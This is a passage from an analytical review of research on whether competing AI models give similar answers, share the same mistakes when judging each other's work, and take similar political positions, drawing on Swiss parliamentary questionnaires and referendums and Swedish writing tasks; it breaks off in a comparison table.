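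Buyers who compare models on the same tests reward the model that does best alone, and Raghavan shows that this can be the wrong model for a competitive market. He also discusses LMArena, a site where people vote between two anonymous answers, and suspects that a choice among more than two would produce a different ranking. With Steiner's numbers, an assistant that gives the minority's answer loses every two-way vote against a majority assistant by 72 to 28, and ranks last. In a five-way vote against four majority assistants, it comes first with 28 per cent, because the other four split their supporters at 18 per cent each. A developer who wants to climb a ranking built on two-way votes therefore has a reason to move towards the majority.

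A bank that puts an assistant on its website gains little if the assistant has opinions on rent control, and could lose customers over them. Business buyers like this resemble the readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model who all agree. They want the same thing, so rivals supply the same thing and compete on price and quality. A company that sells one model both to banks and to the public will find it simplest to make it cautious with everyone. The strength of this pressure depends on how much of the company's income comes from businesses, and the company could in principle tune its consumer products differently.

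*Cheap fine-tuning* is the assumption that helps the case for competition most. If training a model costs 30 units but adapting an existing one costs only 2, serving Y's 28 per cent becomes profitable, either for one of the two companies already in the market or for a newcomer who starts from a free model. Minorities of 5 per cent would be worth serving too. Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shows that a developer may see a commercial opening in being politically different from its rivals, though xAI trains its own models. A niche product needs customers who want its viewpoint enough to give up the better-known assistant or to use both. Many may settle for X, as in the third column of the table, if it writes better code and answers their letters. The saving also depends, like LeCun's remedy, on whether fine-tuning can shift a viewpoint.

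Gentzkow and Shapiro's mechanism needs readers to learn who was wrong. They can learn this when assistants give a drug dose, a date or an election result, and rivals have a strong incentive to publicise one another's mistakes. They learn it slowly when the question is how rent caps affect building, because the evidence takes years to arrive and people then dispute it. They don't learn it at all when the question is how much a tenant's security is worth. Rivals also can't expose a slanted answer they haven't seen, and assistants answer in private.

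## Do different models give the same answers to open-ended questions?

Many requests, such as "name a tree" or "write a metaphor about time", have no single right answer, so when models give the same response, it can't be because they have all found the truth. Researchers who test models on such requests have found a good deal of similarity. They disagree about how much of it exceeds the similarity people would show, and most of their tests don't deal directly with politics.

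### A hundred requests and a river

The current dispute began with *Artificial Hivemind*, which collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. The paper tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported on 25 models in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times, at settings that allow considerable randomness, and the paper scored the answers by embedding similarity.

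When one model answered the same request 50 times, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81. Asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote the same motto, word for word, for a self-help page.

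The team also pooled all 1,250 answers to each request and took the 50 that were most alike. On average, those 50 came from about eight different models. If each model had answered in its own distinct way, all 50 would have come from one model.

In September 2026 Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined this evidence, beginning with its best-known example. An earlier version of the paper had reported that the models' metaphors for time formed two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer's team collected 750 new time metaphors from 15 models made by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and had a language model list what each answer compared time to. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of the answers and the weaver in 13.6 per cent. Sculptors, pickpockets, glaciers and about thirty other images also appeared, sometimes alongside other metaphors in the same answer. In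 2,150 answers that the original team shared, the river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent.

The two clusters came from a plot that reduced the embeddings to two dimensions. When Schaeffer's team made similar plots from their own data, each captured only 25 to 41 per cent of the variation. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* more cautiously describes "two visually prominent regions" in the plot.

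This correction does not make the models look diverse, and Schaeffer's team do not claim otherwise. One dominant idea gives less variety than two equal ones. If 80.5 per cent of answers mention the river, two answers picked at random will both mention it about 65 per cent of the time. Among the 617 answers that used a single metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. These counts use no embeddings, so they are better evidence of a shared default than the similarity scores that started the argument. They don't show that the models are narrower than people, because the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time and human writers might choose it nearly as often.

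### How much similarity survives a fairer test?

The second dispute is about the 0.8 threshold, which many pairs of answers pass even though their ideas differ. The table repeats the figure for how many do and adds two comparisons.

| Pairs of answers | Share above 0.8 similarity (%) |
|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.05 |
| Same request, different ideas (a language model sorted the ideas) | 20 |
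| Same request, different ideas (a clustering method sorted them) | 32 |
| Same request, all pairs, as *Artificial Hivemind* reported | 61 |

The last figure is two to three times those for different ideas, so some convergence remains. But it comes from the original team's measurements of repetition within single models, so it is weak evidence of whether rival models agree. The average similarities between models, which range from 0.71 to 0.82, are more relevant. Different ideas, such as a river and a thief, score about 0.7. The least similar pairs of models were therefore about as far apart as different ideas, while the most similar pairs were about 40 per cent of the way from 0.7 to identical text. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that its randomly paired answers are "not a matched baseline".

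The finding that about eight models supplied the 50 most similar answers is equally hard to interpret. Schaeffer's team calculate that about 22 of the 25 models would have appeared if they had been impossible to tell apart. Eight is closer to complete separation than to complete mixing, but nobody knows how many of 25 varied writers would appear in the same test.

The two teams also disagreed about the remedy. The original team tried min-p, a way of picking each next word that its inventors promote as adding variety, but the answers stayed alike. They concluded that developers would have to change how they train models. Schaeffer's team replied that the inventors' own human evaluations show no gain in diversity, so min-p's failure is not evidence about other methods. They then tried the easiest alternative, rewording the request in five ways chosen in advance. All five raised the embedding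 measures of diversity within each model and across the whole pool.

Rewording the requests increased the variety within each model more than the differences between the models' average answers, which matter most for competition. On one of the three measures, those differences did not grow at all. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 34 per cent of the answers that the labelling model could sort. But the share it could not sort roughly doubled, and the team did not check whether the new answers were good. Rewording a request seems to make each model less repetitive without clearly making the models differ more from one another.

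### Comparing models with people

Two other studies compare models with people. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard tests of creative thinking. In one, they listed unusual uses for an everyday object such as a fork. In another, they started from a given word and wrote a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. In the third, they named ten words as unrelated to each other as possible.

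Individually, the models matched or beat the people, but their answers resembled one another far more than the people's did. This held when the researchers kept only one model from each of seven developers, so the similarity does not depend on including closely related models, such as two versions of Llama. Instructing the models to be more creative made their answers slightly more varied, but still less varied than the people's.

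Wenger and Kenett also measured similarity with embeddings, but their design addresses much of the objection to that method. People and models did the same tasks, so a shared topic raised both groups' scores, and lists of words leave little room for a house style. To keep machine-written answers out of the human data, they removed 12 participants they suspected were bots and also used human answers that other psychologists had collected in person before chatbots were common.

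*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested 105 models on 96 prompts, eight times each, and counted exact matches instead of using embeddings. Nearly all the prompts had the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80 per cent of replies. *Oak* and *hammer* each made up 95 per cent in their categories. When told simply to pick a word, the models chose *serendipity* 46 per cent of the time.

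The one-word format did not create this pattern, since 95 per cent of replies still led with *oak* when the length instruction was removed. Nor were the models simply choosing common words. If they had picked among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the top answer would have averaged 12 per cent, but Parikh observed 63 per cent.

To score each model, Parikh calculated how surprising its answers were in light of everyone else's:

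s(a) = −log₂ [ (n(a) + 1) / (N + V) ]

Here n(a) is the number of times the other models gave answer a, N is the total number of answers they gave to that prompt, and V is the number of different answers. Suppose the other 104 models give 832 answers to "Name a cheese", naming eight different cheeses. Of these answers, 419 are cheddar and 104 are gouda. A model that answers cheddar scores −log₂(420/840), or 1 bit. A model that answers gouda scores −log₂(105/840), or 3 bits. Each extra bit means the answer is half as likely among the other models. The added 1 keeps the score finite for an answer no other model gave, which here would score about 9.7 bits.

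A model's score is the average across its answers. Scores ran from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for Phi-4, a Microsoft model. The large developers' assistants clustered near the low, conformist end, and models from Chinese laboratories averaged almost the same as those from leading American ones (1.59 and 1.54 bits). Small open models and those that hobbyists had tuned to play characters gave more unusual answers. The models most people are likely to use therefore differ least on this test.

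Much of the variety among the unusual models was due to chance. When Parikh set them to give their most likely answer every time, one of them, WizardLM-2, fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of any model in that run. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, consistently differed from the other models, answering *gouda* all eight times.

Even models that avoided the most common answer tended to agree on a replacement. Of the answers that named a condiment other than ketchup, 91 per cent were mustard, and of those that named an inventor other than Edison, 95 per cent were Tesla. In an earlier round with 44 models, Parikh asked for an unusual fruit. The number of different answers rose from 4 to 12, but 44 per cent of the answers were durian and 34 per cent were rambutan. Parikh writes that someone who consults three assistants is "drawing three samples from nearly the same distribution".

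Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates whom psychologists had asked, around 2004, to name members of various categories. In 18 of the 20 categories that the two studies shared, the models' answers were more concentrated than the students' first responses. The top answer averaged 69 per cent among the models and 36 per cent among the students. Only 31 per cent of students named *oak* as their first tree. *Orange* was the first fruit for 14 per cent of students but made up 3 of 828 model answers. Parikh also counted one vote per model, to remove the effect of repetition within models. In the 14 categories where this was possible, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students.

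The comparison is not exact, because the students listed as many examples as they could while the models had to choose one. But students at American universities are a narrow group, and a broader one would probably vary more. For example, in one of the two exceptions, where the question asked for a country, 66 per cent of the students began with the United States, while the models chose it in only 2 of 820 answers. The students agreed because they lived in the same place, and students in Kenya or Peru would presumably have agreed on a different country.

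### Claims, physicists and proofs

Trees and condiments are trivial by design. Two further studies look at what models tell people about the world.

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and historical figures from 12 countries. They used 200 differently worded requests for each topic, broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated the effective number of distinct claims each model made on each topic, using the entropy version (q = 1) described earlier.

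Every model offered fewer distinct claims than the top 40 pages of a Google search on the same topic. The search averaged 3,110 distinct claims, 18.7 per cent more than the 2,621 from GPT-5, the most varied model. Models offered more distinct claims when they looked up web pages before answering than when they worked from memory. For topics tied to particular countries, the researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia pages in English and the local language. In five of the eight countries tested, the answers reflected the English pages significantly more than the local-language ones, and the reverse was true in none. The questions were in English, so the result describes the answers an English-speaking user would get.

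These figures describe diversity within each model, and Wright's team did not measure how much the models' claims overlap. The comparison also overstates the variety most people get from either source, since few people read 40 pages on a topic and fewer still ask an assistant 200 questions. The method counts false claims as well as true ones. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright's team suggest that larger models memorise more and so repeat themselves, but smaller models may also make more things up.

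In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) avoid that problem by counting only valid answers. They asked ten models to write about well-known members of various professions and to prove mathematical statements. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten attempts each, the models produced only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list of physicists, most often Einstein.

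Using all ten models helped less than one might hope, since together they covered only 2 to 24 per cent of the Wikipedia list, depending on the profession. That is a harsh standard, because most people on such a list are not famous, and a writer asked for a famous physicist would be right to leave them out. Euclid's proof is a fairer example, because a student who wants a proof has good reason to want a second method too. She could ask ten assistants and would probably never see one unless she asked for it.

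Kirsten and colleagues also found that different models preferred different names and proof strategies within the narrow range the models covered. Two users with different assistants might therefore learn about different people. Models can also often give far more answers than they do by default. The researchers compared a model's "accessible" diversity, measured from its responses to ordinary requests, with its "latent" diversity, measured by repeatedly asking for answers it had not yet given. For some models, the ratio of accessible to latent diversity was as low as 0.01. Asking for several answers at once, or for another one, produced more valid names from every model tested, though some models also began to invent people or misstate their professions.

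### Are models becoming more alike?

The evidence conflicts on whether models' answers are becoming more alike, partly because researchers are measuring different things. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared three years of models on the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and the test that asks for unusual uses of objects. They found a statistically significant fall in diversity over time, but describe their analysis as preliminary. Wright and colleagues found that factual claims became more varied with newer releases in every model family except Qwen.

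Both findings could be true. Each new model might draw on a wider range of facts than its predecessor while rival models draw on the same range. A user who stays with one assistant would then get a wider range of facts than before but gain less from consulting a second. Patel's team also rely on embeddings, so the trend they found could partly reflect a shared writing style.

Parikh's exact matches show no general trend towards conformity in newer models. Newer models from the six largest families initially appeared more conformist, but the overall pattern faded in comparisons between models of similar size. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models did move towards the common answers, as did Claude models until their fifth generation, when several moved away again. The DeepSeek family suggests that a developer can quickly change how varied its models' answers are. Two of its models share the same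 pretrained base, yet one gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories and its successor did so in 7. However, most of the successor's extra variety disappeared when Parikh removed chance from its answers.

### From tree names to viewpoints

No one is harmed when every assistant names the oak, and some people may prefer the standard example. Two models could also both compare time to a river and still disagree about rent caps. None of these studies tested whether models that share examples also share opinions, and Grok 4.5 shows why it is risky to assume they do. It is among the six most conformist models in Parikh's count, although its maker, xAI, sells Grok as an alternative to its rivals' politics.

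The tests show that models can agree strongly even on questions with no single correct answer, so their agreement there can't be explained by their being right.

The results bear more closely on the reasons and examples an assistant selects before anyone reaches a verdict. A voter who asks what to consider about rent caps is asking a question with many good answers, much like a request for a physicist or a proof. If assistants choose considerations as they choose condiments, most will predictably start with the effect on building and then turn to the security of tenants. All of them would leave out less familiar arguments, such as the effect on people who want to move for work. Asking for more would probably produce those arguments, as it produced more names in the tests by Kirsten and colleagues, but a voter who has just read a balanced answer has little reason to suspect that anything is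 missing.

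## Do different models make the same mistakes?

A person who doubts an assistant's answer can ask another assistant. How much she learns from the second answer depends on how often the two assistants make the same mistakes. Researchers can measure this on questions with known answers.

### What five opinions are worth

Suppose five judges answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is right 94 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is right 80 per cent of the time, no better than a single judge.

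Most panels fall somewhere in between. Statisticians describe their position with the error correlation r, which is 0 when one judge's errors are unrelated to another's and 1 when the two always err together. If σ² is the variance of each judge's errors, the average error of n judges has the variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent judges has the variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

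m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent judges. A hundred such judges are equivalent to fewer than 1.7, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. The formula has the same form as the similarity-corrected effective number for equally used models, with error correlation in place of similarity.

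Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, notes that the formula assumes all pairs of judges are about equally correlated. For raw errors, it also requires every judge's errors to have the same variance, according to *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026). The formula describes the average error, and Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) warn in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that it does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

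Two invented panels of five judges show why. In both, each judge is right 80 per cent of the time, and the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.6. The first panel's judges all give the same answer to 60 per cent of the questions and answer the rest independently. Their majority is right about 86 per cent of the time. The second panel's judges always answer independently, but 29 per cent of their questions are misleading. Each judge gets those wrong 68 per cent of the time and always gets the others right. Their majority is right only 76 per cent of the time, which is worse than one judge alone, because most of the judges are usually wrong on a misleading question.

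### The same wrong option

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. The study used the models' answers from two public rankings, one run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and the other, HELM, run by Stanford University.

| Ranking | Models | Questions | Same wrong option if models guessed (%) | Same wrong option observed (%) |
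|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7 | 42.3 |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3 | 60.0 |

Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5 per cent of pairs on HELM agreed more often than they would have by guessing. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim's team knew of no public link between the two.

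More accurate models made more similar errors. By the team's regression estimates for HELM, when two models from different companies were both wrong, an average pair chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time. That rose to about 74 per cent if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. Having the same developer added only about two points. On Hugging Face, accuracy had a smaller effect, about five points, and having the same developer added nearly seven.

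The comparison with guessing exaggerates the problem somewhat. People who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting, so even students who have never met choose the same ones. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong options alike and ignores how hard each question is. The measure also leaves out how often two models both get a question wrong.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* uses a fuller measure, which counts agreement on both right and wrong answers and considers the probability each model gives to every option. Two models that each answer half of a set of ten-option questions correctly should agree on about 28 per cent of them by chance, with both right on 25 per cent and both choosing the same wrong option on 2.8 per cent. If they agree on 60 per cent, their agreement corrected for chance is (0.6 − 0.278)/(1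 − 0.278), or about 0.45.

The researchers applied this measure to 130 models on two sets of hard reasoning questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models that had undergone instruction tuning, a part of post-training.

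The researchers also tested how models mark each other's work, as when a user pastes one assistant's answer into another and asks whether it is correct. Nine models marked the answers of 39 others without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers allowed for the accuracy of the model being marked. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored ten points higher on the multiple-choice version of the test.

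### Do the newest models still err together?

Those two studies used models that are now old. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three rival companies. Each model picked the better response in each of 400 pairs, and the researchers compared its choices with trusted labels. The models were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. Their errors correlated at 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The errors of five much weaker open models, which were right 66 per cent of the time on average, correlated at only 0.20.

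When two models each have an error rate of 8 per cent and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, the second is wrong in about 60 per cent of the cases where the first is wrong (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92). If the two agree, there is about a 5 per cent chance that both are wrong, compared with less than 1 per cent if their errors were independent. A second opinion from a rival company's model is therefore worth having, but on this test it removes less than half the risk of error.

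On a second set of 300 pairs, about the safety of responses, the three models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, but their majority was right only 68 per cent of the time. The second invented panel showed the same pattern. On the first set, the errors of strong and weak models were almost uncorrelated (0.07), and adding the five weak models to a panel of six strong ones doubled its effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. But GPT, Claude and Grok voting alone were more accurate on that set than the mixed panel.

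The evidence is mixed on whether models from different developers are more independent than models from the same developer. Hossain's team found almost the same correlation between strong models from rival companies (0.42) as among three of Google's Gemini models (0.40). *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 judge configurations for labelling products in online shops. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed each of its members.

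In a test by Kohli, different models often made the same mistakes. He gave nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1,000 items asking whether one sentence follows from another. He counted as correct the answer that most of 100 human annotators had chosen. The models' errors overlapped so much that the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges, against 5.8 for the human annotators by the same measure. The models' majority answer was right 72 per cent of the time, no better than the best single model. Independent models with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time. But Kohli deliberately included many items that divide people, so some of the answers counted as wrong are readings that a sizeable minority of people share.

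*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions, a test that does not depend on a poll of annotators. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority was right on 84.3 per cent and the best single model on 90.5 per cent. A user who consulted all 15 would nearly always have seen the correct answer, but would often have had no way to recognise it.

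### Shared mistakes or hard questions?

Jo, Garg and Raghavan argue that much of this apparent similarity depends on the baseline the analyst chooses. They reanalysed the two rankings that Kim's team had used, with 72 models on HELM and 451 on Hugging Face, using a method from educational testing. The method gives each model an ability θ, and each item an easiness d and a number a that measures how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. The chance that a model is right is Φ(aθ + d), where Φ turns any number into a probability. The researchers fitted these values for every answer option, so the baseline also allows for tempting wrong answers.

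When they left out easiness, they found strong excess agreement, as the earlier studies had. When they included it, the excess shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

But the method estimates how hard each question is from the models' own answers. When Jo's team fitted it to OpenAI's models alone, they appeared independent of one another, because any question they all missed counted as hard. As the team added other companies' models, which got some of those questions right, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible. A study that includes only similar models can therefore fail to detect a monoculture.

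The team also proved that a flexible enough baseline can account for any agreement. Three models can produce only eight patterns of right and wrong answers to a question. If the baseline has eight kinds of question, one for each pattern, then a question's kind determines every model's result. No agreement remains unexplained, even if two of the models are copies of each other. For m models, 2ᵐ kinds of question are enough. Less flexible baselines leave some agreement unexplained, but the amount shrinks towards zero as they become more flexible.

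Jo and colleagues advise researchers to include varied models and questions, to decide on theoretical grounds what agreement between models the baseline may explain away, and to find out why if reasonable baselines give different results. Using this approach, they concluded that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, where models cluster by maker and family more than by specialism. They could not reach a conclusion about HELM, whose models may be too similar to one another to reveal any monoculture.

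*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* disagrees. It found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions and concluded that difficulty was not an important factor. Hossain's team used the five weak models to measure how hard each item was for the strong ones. After accounting for difficulty this way, the correlation among strong models stayed at about 0.47 on the first set and fell only from 0.42 to 0.38 on the second. This is good evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the correlation, although models that are right only two thirds of the time may not reliably show which items are hard for much better ones.

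Correcting for question difficulty can hide the risk that a second opinion will repeat the first one's mistake, as with the two classmates who had missed the same chapter. In the second invented panel, the judges' answers were independent after adjusting for question difficulty, so a baseline like Jo's would find no excess agreement. Their majority was still less accurate than a single judge.

### Five models and a thousand claims

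Models from different companies also contradict one another often. Jordanov (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, gave five models 1,000 claims that people had recently submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking platform he heads. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7, Perplexity's Sonar Pro, and Gemini 3 Pro with and without web search. Each had to label every claim true, mostly true, misleading or false, without explanation. All five gave the same label to 328 claims. On 211 others, at least one answered "true" and another "false".

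Some disagreements are only about the label. In the Hacker News thread *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*, a commenter cited the claim that all almonds are grown in California. Four models labelled it false and Claude labelled it misleading, though all five presumably had the information that almonds grow elsewhere too. The models also use the scale differently. Claude used one of the two middle labels for 45 per cent of claims, while Gemini without search did so for 6 per cent.

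In a second test, Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova (2026) defined each of the five labels a model could choose, let every model search the web, and asked for reasons before the verdict. Newer models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, disagreed on 63 per cent of 997 claims. On 23 per cent the verdicts were at least two steps apart on the scale, and on 3 per cent one model chose "true" and another "false". The team warn that the two tests' figures can't be compared because the scale changed. Neither test has verified answers, so they measure how often models disagree but not how accurate they are.

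Models also often disagree on questions with known answers. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) found that leading models of similar accuracy gave different answers to 16 to 38 per cent of the questions on two reasoning tests. Models can disagree this often and still share errors. The table illustrates this with models that each get 70 of 100 ten-option questions right, comparing a pair that make mistakes independently with a pair that share many of their mistakes.

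| Result on 100 questions | Independent models | Models with shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49 | 58 |
| One right, one wrong | 42 | 24 |
| Both wrong, different options | 8 | 10 |
| Both wrong, same option | 1 | 8 |
| **Total on which they disagree** | **50** | **34** |

The second pair make correlated errors, even though they disagree on a third of the questions. They are both wrong twice as often as the independent pair, and they choose the same wrong option eight times as often. The user can tell from a disagreement that at least one of them is wrong, but she has no such warning when they agree. The second pair are wrong in 8 of the 66 cases where they agree, or 12 per cent, against 2 per cent for the independent pair.

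Jordanov acknowledges that the 328 claims on which his five models agreed may contain errors of this kind. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found a clear case when it put false claims circulating online to several chatbots. It asked about an AI-generated picture of an aircraft window, supposedly from a Ryanair flight on which a passenger was nearly sucked out, and most of the chatbots it asked said the image was real.

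## Do different models take the same political and moral positions?

Political and moral questions have no answer key, so researchers can't separate shared knowledge from shared mistakes as they can with a multiple-choice test. They can only compare models' positions with one another and with people's. Rival models give almost identical answers to political questionnaires but differ more over real proposals and moral dilemmas. Sometimes they seem to agree only because most of them avoid taking a side.

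### Political questionnaires

The earliest studies gave models the quizzes and polls that researchers use on people. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) traces the results from 2022 onwards. Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that training on human preferences moved models' opinions towards those of liberal, higher-income people. David Rozado's studies, published between 2023 and 2025, covered 15 political orientation tests and 24 models, and also placed the models left of centre.

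Röttger and colleagues objected in 2024 that the tests were unstable, showing that results on the Political Compass, a popular online quiz, changed with the wording of the prompt. A later study by Sakhawat and colleagues found that wording explained less than 2 per cent of the variation in scores, while the choice of model explained over 90 per cent. If so, one model's exact score means little, but comparisons between models are fairly reliable. A single score also hides differences between issues. Ceron and colleagues found that models leaned left on the environment and welfare but right on law and order.

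Recent models give similar results. The Economist put questions from the World Values Survey, an international study of attitudes, to 25 leading models. *ChatGPT are o orientare politică vizibilă*, from the Romanian news agency Mediafax, reports that nearly all the models were progressive and secular, some more so than Sweden.

Barmettler's own study is the most detailed test of how closely models agree. He used Smartvote, a website that matches Swiss voters with candidates by asking both the same 75 policy questions, such as whether Switzerland should have a national minimum wage. This let him compare the models with the 184 of 200 members of the lower house of parliament who belonged to one of the six main parties and had answered the questionnaire. He left out eight questions that ask people to divide up a budget, although left and right often differ most on these, and put the remaining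 67 to models from 27 families and five countries, with arguments for and against each proposal. The models had to answer yes, rather yes, rather no or no, which he scored as 100, 75, 25 and 0.

All 66 models that answered enough of the questions fell in one narrow region, left of the parliament's average. Along the main left-right axis, they were less spread out than the politicians within each of four of the six parties. The developer's country, the release date and whether the model was open or closed did not predict where a model fell. Barmettler calls the apparent choice among models a "diversity illusion".

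He also scored how closely any two respondents agreed:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared gap / 100²)

Nineteen flagship models, each from a different family, averaged 92.3 per cent agreement with one another, compared with 88.6 per cent among politicians from the same party.

For comparison, two respondents answering at random would score about 69 per cent if they chose among all four answers, and 87.5 per cent if they chose only between "rather yes" and "rather no". In the second case they would be 50 points apart half the time, and because the score squares differences, a 50-point gap counts only a quarter as much as a 100-point gap. Mild answers therefore raise the score even when one is a yes and the other a no. If models give mild answers more often than politicians do, that explains some of their greater unity. But random mild answers would not explain why the models consistently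 agreed least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party, so the models also lean the same way politically.

### Votes on real proposals

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals up to four times a year and receive an official booklet describing them. Barmettler gave nine flagship models the booklet texts for 48 proposals voted on between March 2021 and March 2026, and told them to answer yes or no. His main analysis used the short German summaries. It excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because the model refused to answer 98 per cent of the questions in that form, though only 13 per cent when given the full text.

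The leftward pattern disappeared on the referendum proposals. On the questionnaire, the flagships agreed more with parties further to the left, with an average rank correlation of −0.77 between agreement and a party's left-to-right position. On the referendums, the correlation was slightly positive (+0.34) and not significant for any single model. Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while agreement with the centre-right FDP was only 6 points lower. Five of the eight models came closest to a centrist party, Die Mitte. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict which parties it agreed with on the referendums.

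Barmettler suggests that models approve of progressive principles but reject specific bills when the costs are visible. Left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals ends up closer to the parties that defend the status quo. Grok 4.20 was an extreme case, answering yes to only 3 of the 48 proposals. It rejected 91 per cent of those that would have moved policy in a progressive direction and 94 per cent of those that would have moved it in a conservative one. Mistral's model answered yes to 8, and rejecting most proposals, as both models did, is not a political viewpoint in the usual sense.

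The two tests also differ in that the questionnaire allowed four answers and included arguments on both sides, while the referendum questions allowed two answers and, in the main analysis, included no arguments. Barmettler replies that a change of scale can lower agreement but can't reverse its direction, and that adding the arguments made little difference to most models. His explanation is still tentative because it rests on only eight models.

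The models also differed from one another on the referendums. GPT-5.4 matched the popular result in 47 of the 48 votes (98 per cent) and Grok in 29 (60 per cent). A voter who consulted both would have received opposite advice on 20 proposals (42 per cent). The two must have split on at least 20, because GPT answered yes 23 times and Grok 3 times, and on at most 20, because together they departed from the popular result only 20 times (1 + 19). But the second-closest model to the public matched it in 46 votes, so it can have differed from GPT on at most three.

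GPT's near-perfect match may reflect memorization, since its training text probably included reports of many of the results. Among models with known release dates, Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on votes held after release, but some of these comparisons rest on only eight votes. If several models had memorized the results, they would look more alike than their judgement alone would make them.

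The language of the question sometimes mattered as much as the choice of model. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in German, French, Italian and Romansh on 98 per cent of proposals, but Mistral's model did so on only 50 per cent and Llama 4 Maverick on 58 per cent. Llama answered yes to 65 per cent of the proposals in German and 94 per cent in Italian. These shifts did not match the actual difference in how German-speaking and French-speaking cantons vote. Two neighbours who use the same assistant in different languages could therefore get different advice.

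### Essays and role-play

People ask assistants to write things but rarely ask how they would vote. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on writing requests before Sweden's September 2026 election. The researchers took 97 policy propositions from popular Swedish voter guides, such as "Sweden should introduce a third legal gender", and added ten of their own. They combined each proposition with 77 writing tasks, including essays, speeches and social media captions. The models received each combination as a neutral request, a request for a case in favour and a request for a case against. They produced 148,302 responses, of which 146,350 contained usable text.

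Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each text on a scale from 2 (only arguments in favour) through 0 (neutral or balanced) to −2 (only arguments against). A model's position on a proposition is its average score across the neutral requests. On the third legal gender, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against, and refused 3 times. Its position is (2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74, or −0.46. The other five models averaged +0.83.

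The researchers compared the six models by correlation, which measures whether two models favour the same propositions over others, and by average gap, which measures how far apart their scores are. For example, if one model scores three propositions at 2, 1 and 0 and another scores them at 0.4, 0.2 and 0, their correlation is a perfect 1 but the average gap is 0.8.

| Model | Average correlation with the other five | Average gap from the other five | Propositions on which most texts were balanced (of 107) |
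|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.24 | 43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 31 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.81 | 0.26 | 11 |
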